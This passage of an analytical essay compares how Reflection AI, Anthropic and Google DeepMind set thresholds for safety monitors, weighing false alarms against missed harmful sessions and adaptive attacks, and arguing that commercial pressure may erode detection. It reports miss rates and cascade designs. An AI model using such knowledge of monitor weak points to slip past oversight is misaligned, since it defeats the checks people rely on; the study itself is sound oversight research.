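Reflection AI's results at two thresholds show how much depends on it. Suppose that people run a million ordinary coding sessions and another 100 sessions are harmful:

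| Target for harmless validation sessions | Ordinary sessions flagged | Harmful sessions detected |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% flagged | 5,600 | 94 |
| At most 1% flagged | 900 | 80 |

The higher threshold spares 4,700 sessions and misses 14 more harmful ones. Under the lower threshold, the users of those 4,700 sessions might complain or switch to a competitor, while under the higher one the company may never learn about the 14 it missed. Because a monitor's alignment tax is easier to see than most of its benefit, commercial pressure is likely to push the threshold up.

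All three developers limited false alarms when they chose their thresholds. Anthropic set its classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, Reflection AI fixed the share of harmless sessions its probe could flag, and Google DeepMind heavily weighted false alarms on ordinary requests. These choices are reasonable, since a monitor that constantly interrupts people will not stay in use. But they also mean that a company can use an improved monitor to catch more attacks, refuse fewer customers, or both.

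The weight given to missed attacks can change which monitor looks best. Kramár and colleagues at first gave them only a fifth of their final weight. Under that weighting, the selected probe had a lower error than any of the Gemini models, but it missed 16.7 percent of short attacks instead of 8.6 percent, and 69.6 percent of adaptive attacks instead of 42.5 percent. They increased the weight because so many attacks were getting through, which is the opposite of what one would expect from commercial pressure. But they made that change during research, before any customer could complain about it.

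A cascade relieves some of the pressure, because a false alarm at the first stage leads to more computation rather than a refusal. Anthropic's probe sends 5.5 percent of traffic to the next stage, but the whole system refuses only 0.05 percent, so about 99 percent of the exchanges the probe flags continue normally. The first threshold can therefore stay low without annoying users. The final threshold remains a business decision, and none of the three papers tracks how one changes after release. A record of each change, with the rates of missed attacks and false alarms before and after it, would show whether companies gradually accept weaker detection to keep customers.
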